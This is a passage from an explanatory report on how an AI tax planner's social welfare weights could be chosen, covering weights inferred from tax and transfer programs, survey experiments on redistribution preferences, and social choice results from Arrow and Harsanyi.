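Researchers can infer weights from spending programs too. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid cash to poor households. A household may rank high in such a program because its welfare is given more weight or because it would benefit more. To separate these two reasons, they used experimental data and machine learning to estimate how much each household would gain in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained the program's ranking of households.

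PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but these households also gained much more from the transfers. After accounting for the larger gains, Björkegren and colleagues found that the implied weight on indigenous households was 11.7% lower than on others, so a gain of 100 pesos for an indigenous household counted the same as a gain of about 88 pesos for another household. A planner who weighted both groups equally would have given indigenous households even higher priority.

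Other weights were closer to what one might expect of an anti-poverty program. Each additional household member raised a household's weight by 5.7%, and having a head with a high school education lowered it by 32.8%. The weight fell by only 0.14% for each 1% increase in income, so a household with twice the income had about a 9% lower weight.

The method assumes that officials care only about the chosen outcomes. If they also wanted to make up for past discrimination, for example, the estimated weights would reflect that aim too. And if officials rank families by need without knowing how much each would gain, the estimated weight on a group they meant to help can be low.

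### Should a designer copy these weights?

The best argument for copying the weights implied by existing tax systems is that they have democratic support, which a weight picked by a programmer for convenience lacks. Lockwood and Weinzierl point out that the US income tax is the subject of frequent public debate and that its top rate is often an issue in presidential elections. Narrow interests may therefore find it harder to control the broad pattern of the income tax than an obscure provision. Lockwood and Weinzierl add that public debate may take account of things economists overlook, such as slow responses to taxes that short studies miss.

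This gives the weights some authority, but not much. Le Grand and colleagues say their own estimates summarize the outcome of the whole political process, including lobbying and the bargaining power of parties. A group that wins a tax break by lobbying gets a higher weight, and a planner that copied the weight would then recommend keeping the tax break as social policy.

Copying the inferred weights also defeats the purpose of searching for a better tax. If the planner uses the same model and data as the economist who inferred them, it will recommend the taxes that already exist. If its assumptions differ, it will recommend a change because of that difference, even though nobody's view of the rich has changed. Suppose an economist assumes an elasticity of 0.25 and infers a weight of 0.69 from the 45% top rate. An AI planner that uses this weight, but whose simulated workers have an elasticity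 of 0.5, will cut the top rate to 29%. If the economist instead assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and infers a weight of 0.39, a planner whose simulated workers have an elasticity of 0.25 will raise the rate to 62%.

Even correctly inferred weights describe only the present system. If a reform halved top earners' disposable income, their weight would stay at 0.69 under an objective that weights people by rank, but would rise under one based on logarithmic utility. Both objectives can fit today's taxes equally well, so a planner considering a very different schedule can't use those taxes to choose between them.

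The weights are more useful for checking an objective than for supplying one. A negative weight may mean that a tax hurts some people without helping anyone, or that the assumed elasticity is wrong, so the elasticity is worth checking first. Comparing weights across programs can show that a government values the same person's dollar differently in its tax code and its benefit rules. A designer can calculate the weights implied by an AI planner's proposed tax schedule and show them to officials next to those of the current system. If the weight on the top 1% falls from 0.6 to nearly zero, officials can debate that change separately from the planner's assumptions about how people respond to taxes.

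## What weights do members of the public choose when asked?

The weights inferred from tax codes mix voters' values with lobbying, coalition bargaining and mistaken beliefs about how people respond to taxes. Researchers can avoid some of these influences by asking people directly how much they value an extra dollar for one person compared with another. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that the vagueness of the term "general welfare" has left economists to hypothesize welfare functions instead of drawing them from society. Several recent studies try to do the latter. Most respondents value an extra dollar for a poorer person more than one for a richer person, but how much more depends heavily on how researchers ask.

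### Moving real money between strangers

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, ran online experiments with 1,965 Americans in December 2021 and 1,992 in December 2022. In the main version, respondents saw pairs of real people with after-tax incomes between $8,000 and $500,000. Each person started with $1,500 from the researchers, and the respondent chose between two ways of moving money from the richer person to the poorer one. The first option always took $500 from the richer person and gave all of it to the poorer one. The second took a larger sum, and the amount the poorer person received varied.

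Suppose a respondent is indifferent between the first option and one that takes $1,375 from the richer person and gives $625 to the poorer person. The second option costs the richer person another $875 and gives the poorer person another $125, so the respondent values the richer person's dollar at 125/875, or one seventh, of the poorer person's. Capozza and Srinivasan narrowed down this point of indifference with four choices per pair, each depending on the one before. Respondents knew that the researchers would carry out one choice by one randomly selected participant. The descriptions of the transfers never mentioned the government, because the researchers wanted to separate people's values from their opinions about how policies work in practice.

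They fitted the answers to the formula *c*^(−*γ*) and found an average *γ* of 0.34. They say this gives a weight of 0.66 to someone with twice the income of a person whose weight is 1. They seem to have multiplied a 100% rise in income by 0.34 to get a 34% fall in weight. The formula gives 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79, so the average respondent is less egalitarian than a weight of 0.66 would imply.

Capozza and Srinivasan compare other weights with a range of 0.3 to 0.6, which covers the median respondent in three of their eight experimental groups. The table applies the formula to this range and to their other benchmarks. The first tax rate in the last column is the actual US average, and the rest are their calculations for an elasticity of 0.25.

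| Source of the weights | *γ* | Weight at twice the income | Weight at ten times the income | Average marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 28% |
| US transfer programs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.54 | not calculated here |
| Public, low estimate | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Public, high estimate | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 53% |
| Logarithmic utility | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 62% |

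By this measure, the public's weights are three to six times as progressive as those implied by the income tax. Using them to set the tax would raise the average marginal rate by 13 to 25 percentage points. They are still much less progressive than the logarithmic weights that economists often assume.

Capozza and Srinivasan interpret any *γ* above zero as a wish for more redistribution than the United States already has, which would be right if transfers were costless. But Hendren's estimates imply that taking a dollar from the rich through the tax schedule delivers much less than a dollar to the poor. A respondent with a *γ* of 0.05 would welcome a costless transfer to a poorer person but should want a less progressive income tax. The *γ* above which respondents should want more redistribution is therefore nearer 0.10 than zero. The 65% of respondents with a *γ* above zero may include some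 who should favor lower taxes on the rich, although a similar share, 67%, said they wanted more redistribution when asked directly.

Taxes fall far short of what people want. Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that politicians giving extra influence to the views of high earners could explain 44 to 58% of the gap. They found this figure by searching for the pattern of influence that best closes the gap, so other evidence would have to establish that politicians really behave this way.

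### The same values, different taxes

The other 35% of respondents gave richer people's dollars more weight. Republicans' *γ* was 0.24 lower than that of Democrats and independents, and *γ* was 0.16 lower among people with above-median incomes than among the rest. Republicans still favored the poorer recipient on average. Differences in welfare weights explained only 8% of the gap between the parties' support for government redistribution.

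Rodemeier and Sun (2026), in *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, asked Americans to make transfers with real money at stake and found strong concern for the poor across the political spectrum. The participants' choices implied far more progressive taxes than any existing political agenda proposes. Rodemeier and Sun attribute the difference to a dislike of government redistribution. Liberals worry that officials will misuse the money, while conservatives object in principle to coercion and the taking of property.

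The registry entry for these experiments, Rodemeier and Sun (2026), *Normative Redistribution Preferences*, reports that in a wave with 1,232 respondents, many chose to give poor families less money directly rather than choose options that gave those families more but also sent more to the US Treasury. A later wave, planned in August 2026, tests this by having respondents choose between giving a family $1,000 untaxed and giving it $2,000 taxed at 45%, which leaves the family with $1,100 and sends $900 to the Treasury. Anyone who picks the first option gives the family $100 less to keep money away from the government.

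Distrust of the government can reverse a person's view of a tax without changing their welfare weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 taxpayers, a higher rate raised about $2,930 after people adjusted their earnings, and the loss to better-off taxpayers counted as $2,400. Someone with those weights who trusts the government supports the increase, but someone who expects it to waste a quarter of the money counts only about $2,200 in benefits and opposes the increase. A planner that copied both people's weights and assumed no waste would recommend the increase to both.

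### Weights on life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked about happiness instead of money. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then judged how important it was to raise someone else's by one point from different starting levels. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of moving a person from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a slider between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

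The median answer was 83 for a move from 3 to 4, 69 for a move from 6 to 7, and 49 for a move from 9 to 10. These answers correspond to an inequality aversion of 0.48, which makes social welfare roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction scores. Under these weights, a policy that raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 ranks above one that raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9, although the second adds more total points.

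Many respondents struggled with the task. Estimated aversion to inequality was −0.10 among the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all, and 0.61 among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense. Confused respondents tended to give every step the same value, so in the data they look like convinced utilitarians. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. But better-educated people found the questions clearer, so dropping the confused answers would also give educated people more say.

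The 0.48 also isn't comparable with the American 0.34, because it measures *ε*, aversion to unequal utilities, and not *γ*, aversion to unequal consumption. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, then of the two people who consume 20,000 and 80,000 dollars, the poorer gains four times as much satisfaction from an extra dollar. If they rate their lives at 6 and 7, an *ε* of 0.48 raises the poorer person's welfare weight to about 4.3 times the richer person's. The American respondents' average *γ* makes it only 1.6 times. The two publics may differ, or perhaps people asked about money consider who is entitled to it, which hardly comes up when they are asked about happiness.

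This estimate also depends on where the scale's zero point is set. If the scale had run from 1 to 11 and respondents had given the same answers, the estimated aversion would have been nearly 0.6.

### Taking from a person or choosing a society

Layard and Oparina compare their result with two older ways of measuring aversion to unequal incomes. In the first, respondents say whether they approve of taking money from a richer person when only part of it reaches a poorer one. Estimates of *γ* from such questions usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5. In the second, respondents choose between imaginary societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality. These choices give values from 1 to over 3. Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo used both methods in a 2010 study and got a low value from the first and a high value from the second.

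For the same two people, a *γ* of 0.3 means that a transfer is worthwhile only if at least 66 cents of each dollar taken from the richer person reaches the poorer one, and that full equality is worth about 6% of total consumption. At a *γ* of 2, 6 cents is enough and equality is worth 36%. A respondent who would give up a third of a society's income for equality but rejects a transfer that loses half its value has no single *γ* that a designer could copy.

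One likely reason is that people who compare societies imagine living in them and fear ending up poor. Their answers then reflect their own dislike of risk as well as their concern for equality. Harsanyi would welcome this, but others would want to keep the two separate. Gambles over life satisfaction seem to have a similar effect. When Crispin Cooper and colleagues offered such gambles to 300 UK adults, their choices implied that a move from 8 to 10 was worth between 2% and about 13% as much as a move from 2 to 4. In Layard and Oparina's survey, it was worth more than half as much. In a direct transfer, by contrast, people may hesitate to take money from an identifiable person who has done nothing wrong.

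Capozza and Srinivasan's own groups show how far small changes in design can move the answer.

| What respondents saw | *γ* |
|---|---|
| First experiment: money taken from the richer person | 0.37 |
| The same final amounts, described as gains for both people | 0.51 |
| Money taken, with a person on $500,000 in every pair instead of one on $70,000 | 0.10 |
| Second experiment: real recipients and real money | 0.53 |
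| Imaginary recipients and imaginary money | 0.76 |
| Income brackets instead of exact incomes, respondent unaffected | 0.07 |
| Income brackets, respondent could be one of the recipients | 0.46 |

Part of the drop in the third row is mechanical, because a respondent who always made the most egalitarian choice would have a *γ* of 2.25 in the standard design but only 0.57 when every pair included the person on $500,000. The last two rows probably reflect self-interest, since half the respondents had incomes below about $33,000 and stood to gain from choices that favored the poor. But a designer can't tell from these explanations which row to use, and the range of 0.3 to 0.6 leaves out the highest and lowest results.

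A new study may show how much of this variation is noise. In a 2025 analysis plan, also titled *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan propose asking 2,000 Americans a simpler question, whether to move money between two people or leave things as they are. They would show some respondents the final incomes each choice produces and flag contradictions, then repeat the task with the same people four weeks later. The registry entry, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, contained no results when they last updated it in August 2025.

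A tax planner's task resembles both kinds of question, so it can't choose between them by picking the closer one. It compares whole tax schedules, as in a choice between societies, but it does so by weighing one person's gain against another's loss, as in a transfer. The choice of question also affects the top rate less than the average rate. Moving *γ* from 0.3 to 1 raises Capozza and Srinivasan's average marginal rate from 41% to 62%. With the earlier assumptions about top incomes, a *γ* of 0.3 already gives a top rate of at least 61% for people who consume 20 times the average, and no amount of inequality aversion would raise it above 73%.

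### Several principles at once

Using a single *γ* also assumes that people care only about how much money someone has. Saez and Stantcheva tested this in their December 2012 survey, which asked roughly 1,100 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk who deserves a tax break. Besides the two families with $35,000 left after tax, respondents compared two people who each earned $30,000, one by working 60 hours a week at $10 an hour and the other 20 hours at $30. They also compared a person who loves expensive restaurants and always feels short of money with a frugal person who has the same income. A strict utilitarian would give the tax break to the big spender, who gets more out of an extra dollar. Saez and Stantcheva concluded that the public's views are inconsistent with standard utilitarianism.

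Matthew Weinzierl argued in 2014 that people combine utilitarian aims with "equal sacrifice", the principle that taxes should reduce everyone's utility by the same amount. With logarithmic utility, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage of their income, which redistributes far less than maximizing total utility would. A respondent who gives some weight to both principles will appear only mildly averse to inequality, even if they care a great deal about the poor.

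The source of wealth also matters. Stumpf and Uebelmesser (2025), in *Preferences for Wealth Redistribution*, asked 727 people in Germany whether a person with more than a million euros should pay a one-time wealth tax of 10%. They described the person as coming from a rich or poor family, and as having been lucky or worked hard.

| | Worked hard | Got lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Poor family | 37% support the tax | 42% |
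| Rich family | 49% | 56% |

A rich family background raised support by 11.6 percentage points, and luck raised it by 4.5. Respondents' views therefore seem closer to Roemer's rule, which compensates for family background, than to a general rule against luck. Self-interest may also play a part, since a rich family background raised support by 17.4 points among the poorest 40% of respondents, compared with 7.7 among the others.

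An income tax must treat these four people alike if their incomes are the same. Capozza and Srinivasan's method allows for this by asking only about income. Respondents can guess how many people at each income were lucky, hardworking or well-born, and give an average weight. That weight can be used for a small reform to the current tax. But if a large reform changed who earns high incomes, or if the guesses were wrong, the same respondents might want different weights.

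### Using the answers

Surveys show that some objectives don't match typical opinion. Most respondents reject weighting everyone's dollars equally, and maximin is far more extreme than the median answer in any of these surveys. A designer who wants a number from the public still has several choices to make within that range.

When respondents disagree, their average weight can favor either the poorer or the richer person, depending on which way the ratio is expressed. Suppose one respondent has a *γ* of 1.2 and another has one of −0.5, and they compare a person who has $20,000 with one who has $80,000. The first respondent counts the poorer person's dollar as 5.3 times the richer person's, and the second counts it as half, for an average of 2.9. If the designer instead asks how much the richer person's dollar is worth relative to the poorer person's, the answers are 0.19 and 2, and their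 average of 1.1 gives the richer person the higher weight. Using the median respondent avoids this reversal but ignores how strongly the others disagree.

People's beliefs about the economy can also affect the weights they choose. Capozza and Srinivasan cite earlier research, including Stefanie Stantcheva's 2021 study of how people reason about taxes, as evidence that concern about efficiency has little effect on views about redistribution. Yet in their data, other opinions, mainly about whether inequality harms society and whether taxing high earners hurts the economy, accounted for about half of the link between people's weights and their support for redistribution. A respondent who gives the rich more weight to protect the economy has already allowed for the damage from taxes. A planner that copies this weight and then simulates how taxes discourage work will count that damage twice.

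Correcting people's factual mistakes might not change the weights much. Capozza and Srinivasan found that misperceptions about social mobility, tax levels and the number of people on low incomes did not explain their respondents' weights. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues gave information about inequality and taxes to randomly chosen groups from a sample of about 4,000 Americans. Many more of those who received it saw inequality as a problem, but their views about policy changed only slightly.

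A more direct check is to show people the taxes that their weights produce. Sun (2026), in *What makes redistribution popular?*, asked 750 people in July 2026 whether they supported policies calculated by a planner. One policy came from the standard Mirrlees problem, and another from a version with an extra penalty for discouraging work. The registry entry gives no results, but the design is useful because someone may sincerely choose a weight and then reject the tax schedule that follows from it. The designer would need to know which answer that person would stand by.

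A survey can establish that many people hold a view, but even a stable and well-informed answer would not show that a weight is just. Hammitt (2026) argues that there is no objective method for comparing people's wellbeing, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgment. Layard and Oparina agree that the choice is ethical and has no scientific answer, though they also call their survey weights "ethically grounded". The recipients in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiments were all adult US citizens, so their results contain no weight for a child or a foreign resident. If a later survey included foreign residents and most respondents gave them nothing, the designer would have an accurate measurement of public opinion but would still have to decide whether to act on it.

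## Do impossibility theorems rule out a neutral way to combine people's views?

A designer who decides to follow public opinion still needs a rule for turning conflicting views into one objective. Social choice theory studies such rules. In its best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. A designer can avoid this result by using more information than rankings or by limiting the disagreements the rule has to handle, but either approach requires a value judgment.

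### A cycle over low, middle and high taxes

Suppose three voters rank three tax schedules.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Middle | High |
| 2 | Middle | High | Low |
| 3 | High | Low | Middle |

Voter 3 wants high taxes that pay for excellent public schools and clinics. If that isn't possible, this voter would rather have low taxes and use private schools and clinics than pay moderate taxes for public services not worth using.

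Voters 1 and 3 prefer low taxes to middle ones, voters 1 and 2 prefer middle taxes to high ones, and voters 2 and 3 prefer high taxes to low ones. Every schedule loses a majority vote to another, so a planner that always switched to the schedule a majority preferred would never stop. (Sher's cycle looks similar but arises from a single set of weights.)

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

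- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one schedule to another, the social ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.
- The social ranking of two schedules depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more schedules, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives a schedule one point each time a voter ranks it above another schedule, fails the fifth. In the example, all three schedules tie with three points each. If voter 2 now prefers high taxes to middle taxes, middle taxes drop to two points and fall behind low taxes, even though no voter has changed their mind about low versus middle. This is a problem for an AI planner because it never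 examines every possible schedule, so its choice between two schedules could depend on which others its search happened to find.

Arrow allowed that a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people need not handle people who want smaller slices. But majority preferences can still form a cycle when everyone is selfish. Suppose three people share $90,000. In thousands of dollars, a majority prefers (0, 50, 40) to (50, 40, 0), a majority prefers (40, 0, 50) to (0, 50, 40), and a majority prefers (50, 40, 0) to (40, 0, 50).

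Even when a vote has a clear winner, people's rankings don't show who is worst off, which is what a tax designer most needs to know. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, consider divisions in which one person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest. Majority voting and the Borda count both rank (0, 45, 45) above (10, 40, 40) and (20, 35, 35). The rankings show that two people gain and one loses, but not that the loser is already the poorest.

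### What can the planner compare?

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that this lack of information causes the impossibility. Nebel explains in *Ethics without numbers* (2023) that versions of Arrow's conditions become consistent once the rule can use utilities that are comparable between people. The possible objectives then depend on what the planner can compare.

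Suppose a low tax gives a richer person a utility of 9 and a poorer person a utility of 2, while a high tax gives them 5 and 4. The table shows three ways to change these numbers.

| Utilities (richer, poorer) | Low tax | High tax | Tax with the larger sum | Tax with the better-off worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9, 2 | 5, 4 | Low | High |
| Logarithm of every number | 2.2, 0.7 | 1.6, 1.4 | High | High |
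| 10 added to the poorer person's numbers | 9, 12 | 5, 14 | Low | Low |
| Poorer person's numbers tripled | 9, 6 | 5, 12 | High | Low |

If the planner can tell only who is better off than whom, the second row describes the same facts as the first, and only maximin gives the same answer in both. If the planner can compare only one person's gains with another's losses, the third row describes the same facts as the first, and only the sum gives the same answer in both. If the planner can make neither comparison, the fourth row describes the same facts as the first, and neither objective gives the same answer in both.

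D'Aspremont and Gevers collect the general results. Without any comparisons of well-being between people, only dictatorship satisfies Arrow's other conditions. This remains true even if the planner can compare the sizes of each person's own gains and losses, for instance from that person's choices between gambles.

Comparing levels makes maximin possible, along with its refinement leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Suppose the planner also treats people alike, counts every gain that harms nobody as an improvement, and ignores anyone whom a choice does not affect. With more than two people, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. Excluding the mirror image requires a further condition, a mild requirement of equity.

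Comparing only people's gains and losses leads to the utilitarian sum. The mathematician John Milnor found a short proof. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 8 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 5. A planner that treats people alike can reorder the first pair as 2 and 8. Because only gains and losses matter, it can also subtract 2 from the first person's utility under both policies, and 5 from the second person's. This leaves 0 and 3 under one policy and 3 and 0 under the other. These are the same numbers in a different order, so the policies are equally good. The same steps work for any two policies with equal totals.

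A planner that can compare both levels and gains in well-being across people can also weight people by rank, as equality-times-productivity does with coins. The standard formula with inequality aversion *ε* requires these comparisons and a fixed zero point.

These results assume that a planner must rank policies the same way after a change in how utility is measured. Nebel objects that the usual statement of this requirement is too strong, because it treats a real doubling of everyone's welfare the same as a change of units. Echenique and colleagues describe a planner whose inequality aversion changes as society becomes better off. This planner would fail the requirement, but a designer could have good reasons for wanting such a planner.

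### Where would the comparisons come from?

Piketty and Saez applied the same utility curve to everyone and treated its shape as a value judgment. Other economists have tried to rely less on such judgments.

One method gives each person's worst policy a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, then adds up the scores. Arrow objected that adding a policy everyone considers worst can change the winner. Suppose two people slightly prefer a low tax and a third strongly prefers a high one. With only those two options, the low tax wins by 2 to 1. Then the program finds a ruinous schedule that all three consider worst. The scores might now be 1, 1 and 0.1 for the low tax and 0.9, 0.9 and 1 for the high tax, which wins by 2.8 to 2.1. D'Aspremont and Gevers answer that the objection is weaker if the scale includes the worst imaginable outcome from the start. The designer must then decide what that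 outcome is and accept that the difference between worst and best matters equally for everyone.

In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), Argenziano and Gilboa propose using the smallest difference a person can notice as that person's unit of utility. For example, a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a spoonful. They prove from a weak consistency condition that society should maximize a weighted sum of utilities in which everyone's smallest noticeable difference counts the same, an idea Edgeworth proposed in 1881. They call this "one person one vote", in contrast to the "one dollar one vote" weights implicit in competitive markets.

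The unit is measurable in principle, but using it is still a moral choice. Suppose two people have logarithmic utility, and one notices changes in consumption of 2% or more while the other notices only changes of 4% or more. The more perceptive person's utility gets about twice the weight, but few people would consider that a reason to tax that person less. Argenziano and Gilboa do not suggest measuring everyone's perception, and they mention health and age as possible proxies.

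A third method avoids comparing units by multiplying people's gains over a starting point, following the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. However, the method ranks only policies that make everyone better off than at the starting point. If that point is the current tax system, the planner cannot evaluate any reform that takes money from the rich without compensating them.

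### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from three assumptions about risk. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility. The planner ranks them by the expected value of its own social score. The planner also respects unanimity. If everyone considers two prospects equally good, so does the planner. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

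To see why a sum follows, suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 8 and 2, and another gives them 4 and 6. A coin toss between the policies gives them expected utilities of 6 and 4. Because the planner maximizes its expected score, the coin toss scores halfway between the two policies. A policy that gives 6 and 4 for certain must have the same score, since both people consider it as good as the coin toss. The same argument works for any two policies and any odds, so the score must be a sum of the utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

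The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choices between gambles, so a weight of 1 on the doubled numbers is the same as a weight of 2 on the original ones. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve this until someone puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. The weights can make a large difference to taxes. Two of Heathcote and Tsujiyama's planners, for example, maximized sums of this kind with different Pareto weights and chose average marginal tax rates of 8.2% and 49.1%.

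The premises can also be disputed. In an example that the economist Peter Diamond proposed in 1967 and others later developed, two identical people could each receive a benefit worth one unit of utility. The planner can give it to the first person, toss a coin to decide who gets it, or toss a coin to decide whether both get it or neither does. With equal weights, all three options have an expected score of 1. Many people prefer the second option to the first because it gives both people a chance. But if it makes no difference which person gets the benefit, a planner that maximizes expected utility cannot prefer tossing a coin to giving it to the first person. Many people also prefer the third option to the second because it never leaves the two unequal. That preference violates unanimity about prospects, since each person has a 50% chance of the benefit under both options.

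*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on AI alignment, uses the theorem to argue against adding a term for equality to an AI's objective. The argument assumes that the theorem's premises are more trustworthy than the intuition that equality matters. Diamond's example weakens this argument, because a concern for fairness can be a reason to reject the premises. The theorem still allows heavy redistribution of money, since a dollar may add much more utility for a poor person than for a rich one.

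### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In an earlier argument for the utilitarian sum, Harsanyi imagined a rational person with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he believed that this equal chance gives everyone's utility equal weight. But the person still has to put different people's utilities on one scale, so the argument does not remove the need to compare them.

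John Rawls used a similar "veil of ignorance" to argue for maximin. In the earlier example of people with $20,000 and $80,000, Harsanyi's chooser, with logarithmic utility, would give up up to 20% of total consumption to reach full equality, while Rawls's would give up almost 60%.

Rawls gave his choosers no basis for estimating their odds of ending up rich or poor, which makes caution more reasonable. A tax designer knows roughly how many people have each income, so ignoring those numbers needs a moral reason, such as the belief that benefits to many people cannot justify a worse life for a few. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves describes maximin as a highly non-standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

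Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies to both of Harsanyi's arguments. The utilities in his theorems describe how people choose between gambles, and the proofs don't show that they measure how well people's lives go. Suppose a person's choices between gambles imply that their utility is the logarithm of their consumption, but their true welfare is the square root of their consumption. The logarithm of consumption is twice the logarithm of welfare, so a planner that adds up these utilities is adding up logarithms of welfare, which is the standard formula with an *ε* of 1. Harsanyi would call this planner utilitarian, while Sen and Weymark would say it gives extra weight to people with low welfare.

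Harsanyi called Sen's distinction a "camouflage operation" because the planner would choose the same policies under either description. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" may never have been precise enough to settle the question. She compares the question to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which.

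Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) observe that economists who rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further. Some philosophers still consider Harsanyi's case strong. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being.

Harsanyi's premises limit which *γ* a tax designer can choose. If everyone chooses between gambles according to logarithmic utility and has the same Pareto weight, Harsanyi's planner must use a *γ* of 1. A planner with a *γ* of 2 would sometimes reject a gamble that everyone wants, as in Kaplow's example. The designer has to decide whether rejecting it is paternalism or a proper concern for the people who would lose.

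### Combining opinions about the weights

Sen (1999) describes social choice as relating social judgments to people's "views and interests". For taxes, these can conflict. A surgeon who earns $300,000 has an interest in low taxes but may believe that a poor person's dollar should count ten times as much as her own. A planner that adds up utilities uses only her interest, while one that follows Capozza and Srinivasan's survey uses only her opinion. Counting everyone's opinion equally does not guarantee that their interests count equally, because the survey can still produce very unequal welfare weights.

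Arrow's theorem is harder to escape for opinions than for interests. It makes some sense to say that a poor person gains more from a dollar than a rich person loses, but it is much less clear what would make one person's moral conviction twice as strong as another's, or why a stronger conviction should count for more.

A designer can simplify the problem by asking everyone for a single number, such as *γ*. People's preferences over a single number are often single-peaked, meaning each person has a favorite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. If so, majority voting with an odd number of voters produces no cycles, and the median favorite beats every alternative. The median voter model of elections over taxes relies on the same result.

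Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in the three-voter cycle are not single-peaked under any ordering of the schedules. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. In the cycle, each schedule is somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

Suppose five people favor *γ* values of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2. The average is 0.76 and the median is 0.5. If the planner uses the average, the person who favors 1 can move the result to 1 by answering 2.2, if the others answer honestly. The others can exaggerate too. The table shows where the average settles if people answer on a slider that starts at zero and each person chooses the answer that brings the average closest to the value they favor.

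| Highest answer the slider allows | Average of honest answers | Average of strategic answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With the longest slider, one determined person gets their way even when everyone else answers zero. So whoever designs the slider can influence the result more than most respondents can. In a survey of 2,000 people, one exaggerated answer would hardly matter, but an organized campaign could.

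The median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The person who favors 1 cannot raise the median by giving a higher answer, and an answer below 0.5 could only lower it. But the median ignores how strongly the others disagree, so if 51% of people favor a *γ* of 0 and 49% favor 2, the median is 0.

Choosing one respondent at random and using their answer also removes the incentive to exaggerate and gives everyone the same chance of deciding. Capozza and Srinivasan did something like this when they carried out one choice made by one random participant. It worked for a small transfer, but setting a country's taxes that way would be a large risk.

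The median is also less straightforward when people disagree about more than one thing. Suppose *a* is 1.5 in the earlier formula for the top tax rate, and three people hold these views.

| Person | Weight on top earners | Elasticity | Top rate they favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Median of the column | 0 | 0.25 | 40% |

The median weight and the median elasticity together imply a top rate of 73%, although two of the three people want 40%. The designer has to decide whether to combine people's reasons or their conclusions. Greaves reports one argument for combining reasons, from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs deserve less deference. A designer who agrees could take the weight from the public and the elasticity from research. Person 1 might then face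 a tax rate far above what they asked for, because they overestimated how strongly top earners respond to taxes.

### Which escapes are open to a tax designer?

The theorems leave several workable procedures, and none of them is neutral.

| Way around Arrow's theorem | What it allows | Judgment the designer has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well off people are | Maximin and leximin | What counts as being well off, and whether the worst-off should have absolute priority |
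| Compare gains and losses | A sum of utilities | Which common scale to use, and whether everyone's utility counts equally |
| Compare both and fix a zero point | The standard formula with any *ε* | Where zero lies, and how averse to inequality to be |
| Rescale everyone from 0 to 1 | A sum of rescaled utilities | Which best and worst outcomes to use, and whether everyone's range matters equally |
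| Ask for one number and take the median | A *γ* that no majority would change | Which number to ask for, whom to ask, and whether to ignore how far apart the answers are |

A designer can use one method for interests and another for opinions. For example, the planner could apply the same utility curve to everyone's consumption and set the curve's *γ* to the median survey answer. This would treat people alike in both respects and give respondents no reason to exaggerate. But by asking only about *γ*, the designer excludes in advance the view that weights should depend on how hard a person works.

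## What happens when redistribution is put to a vote?

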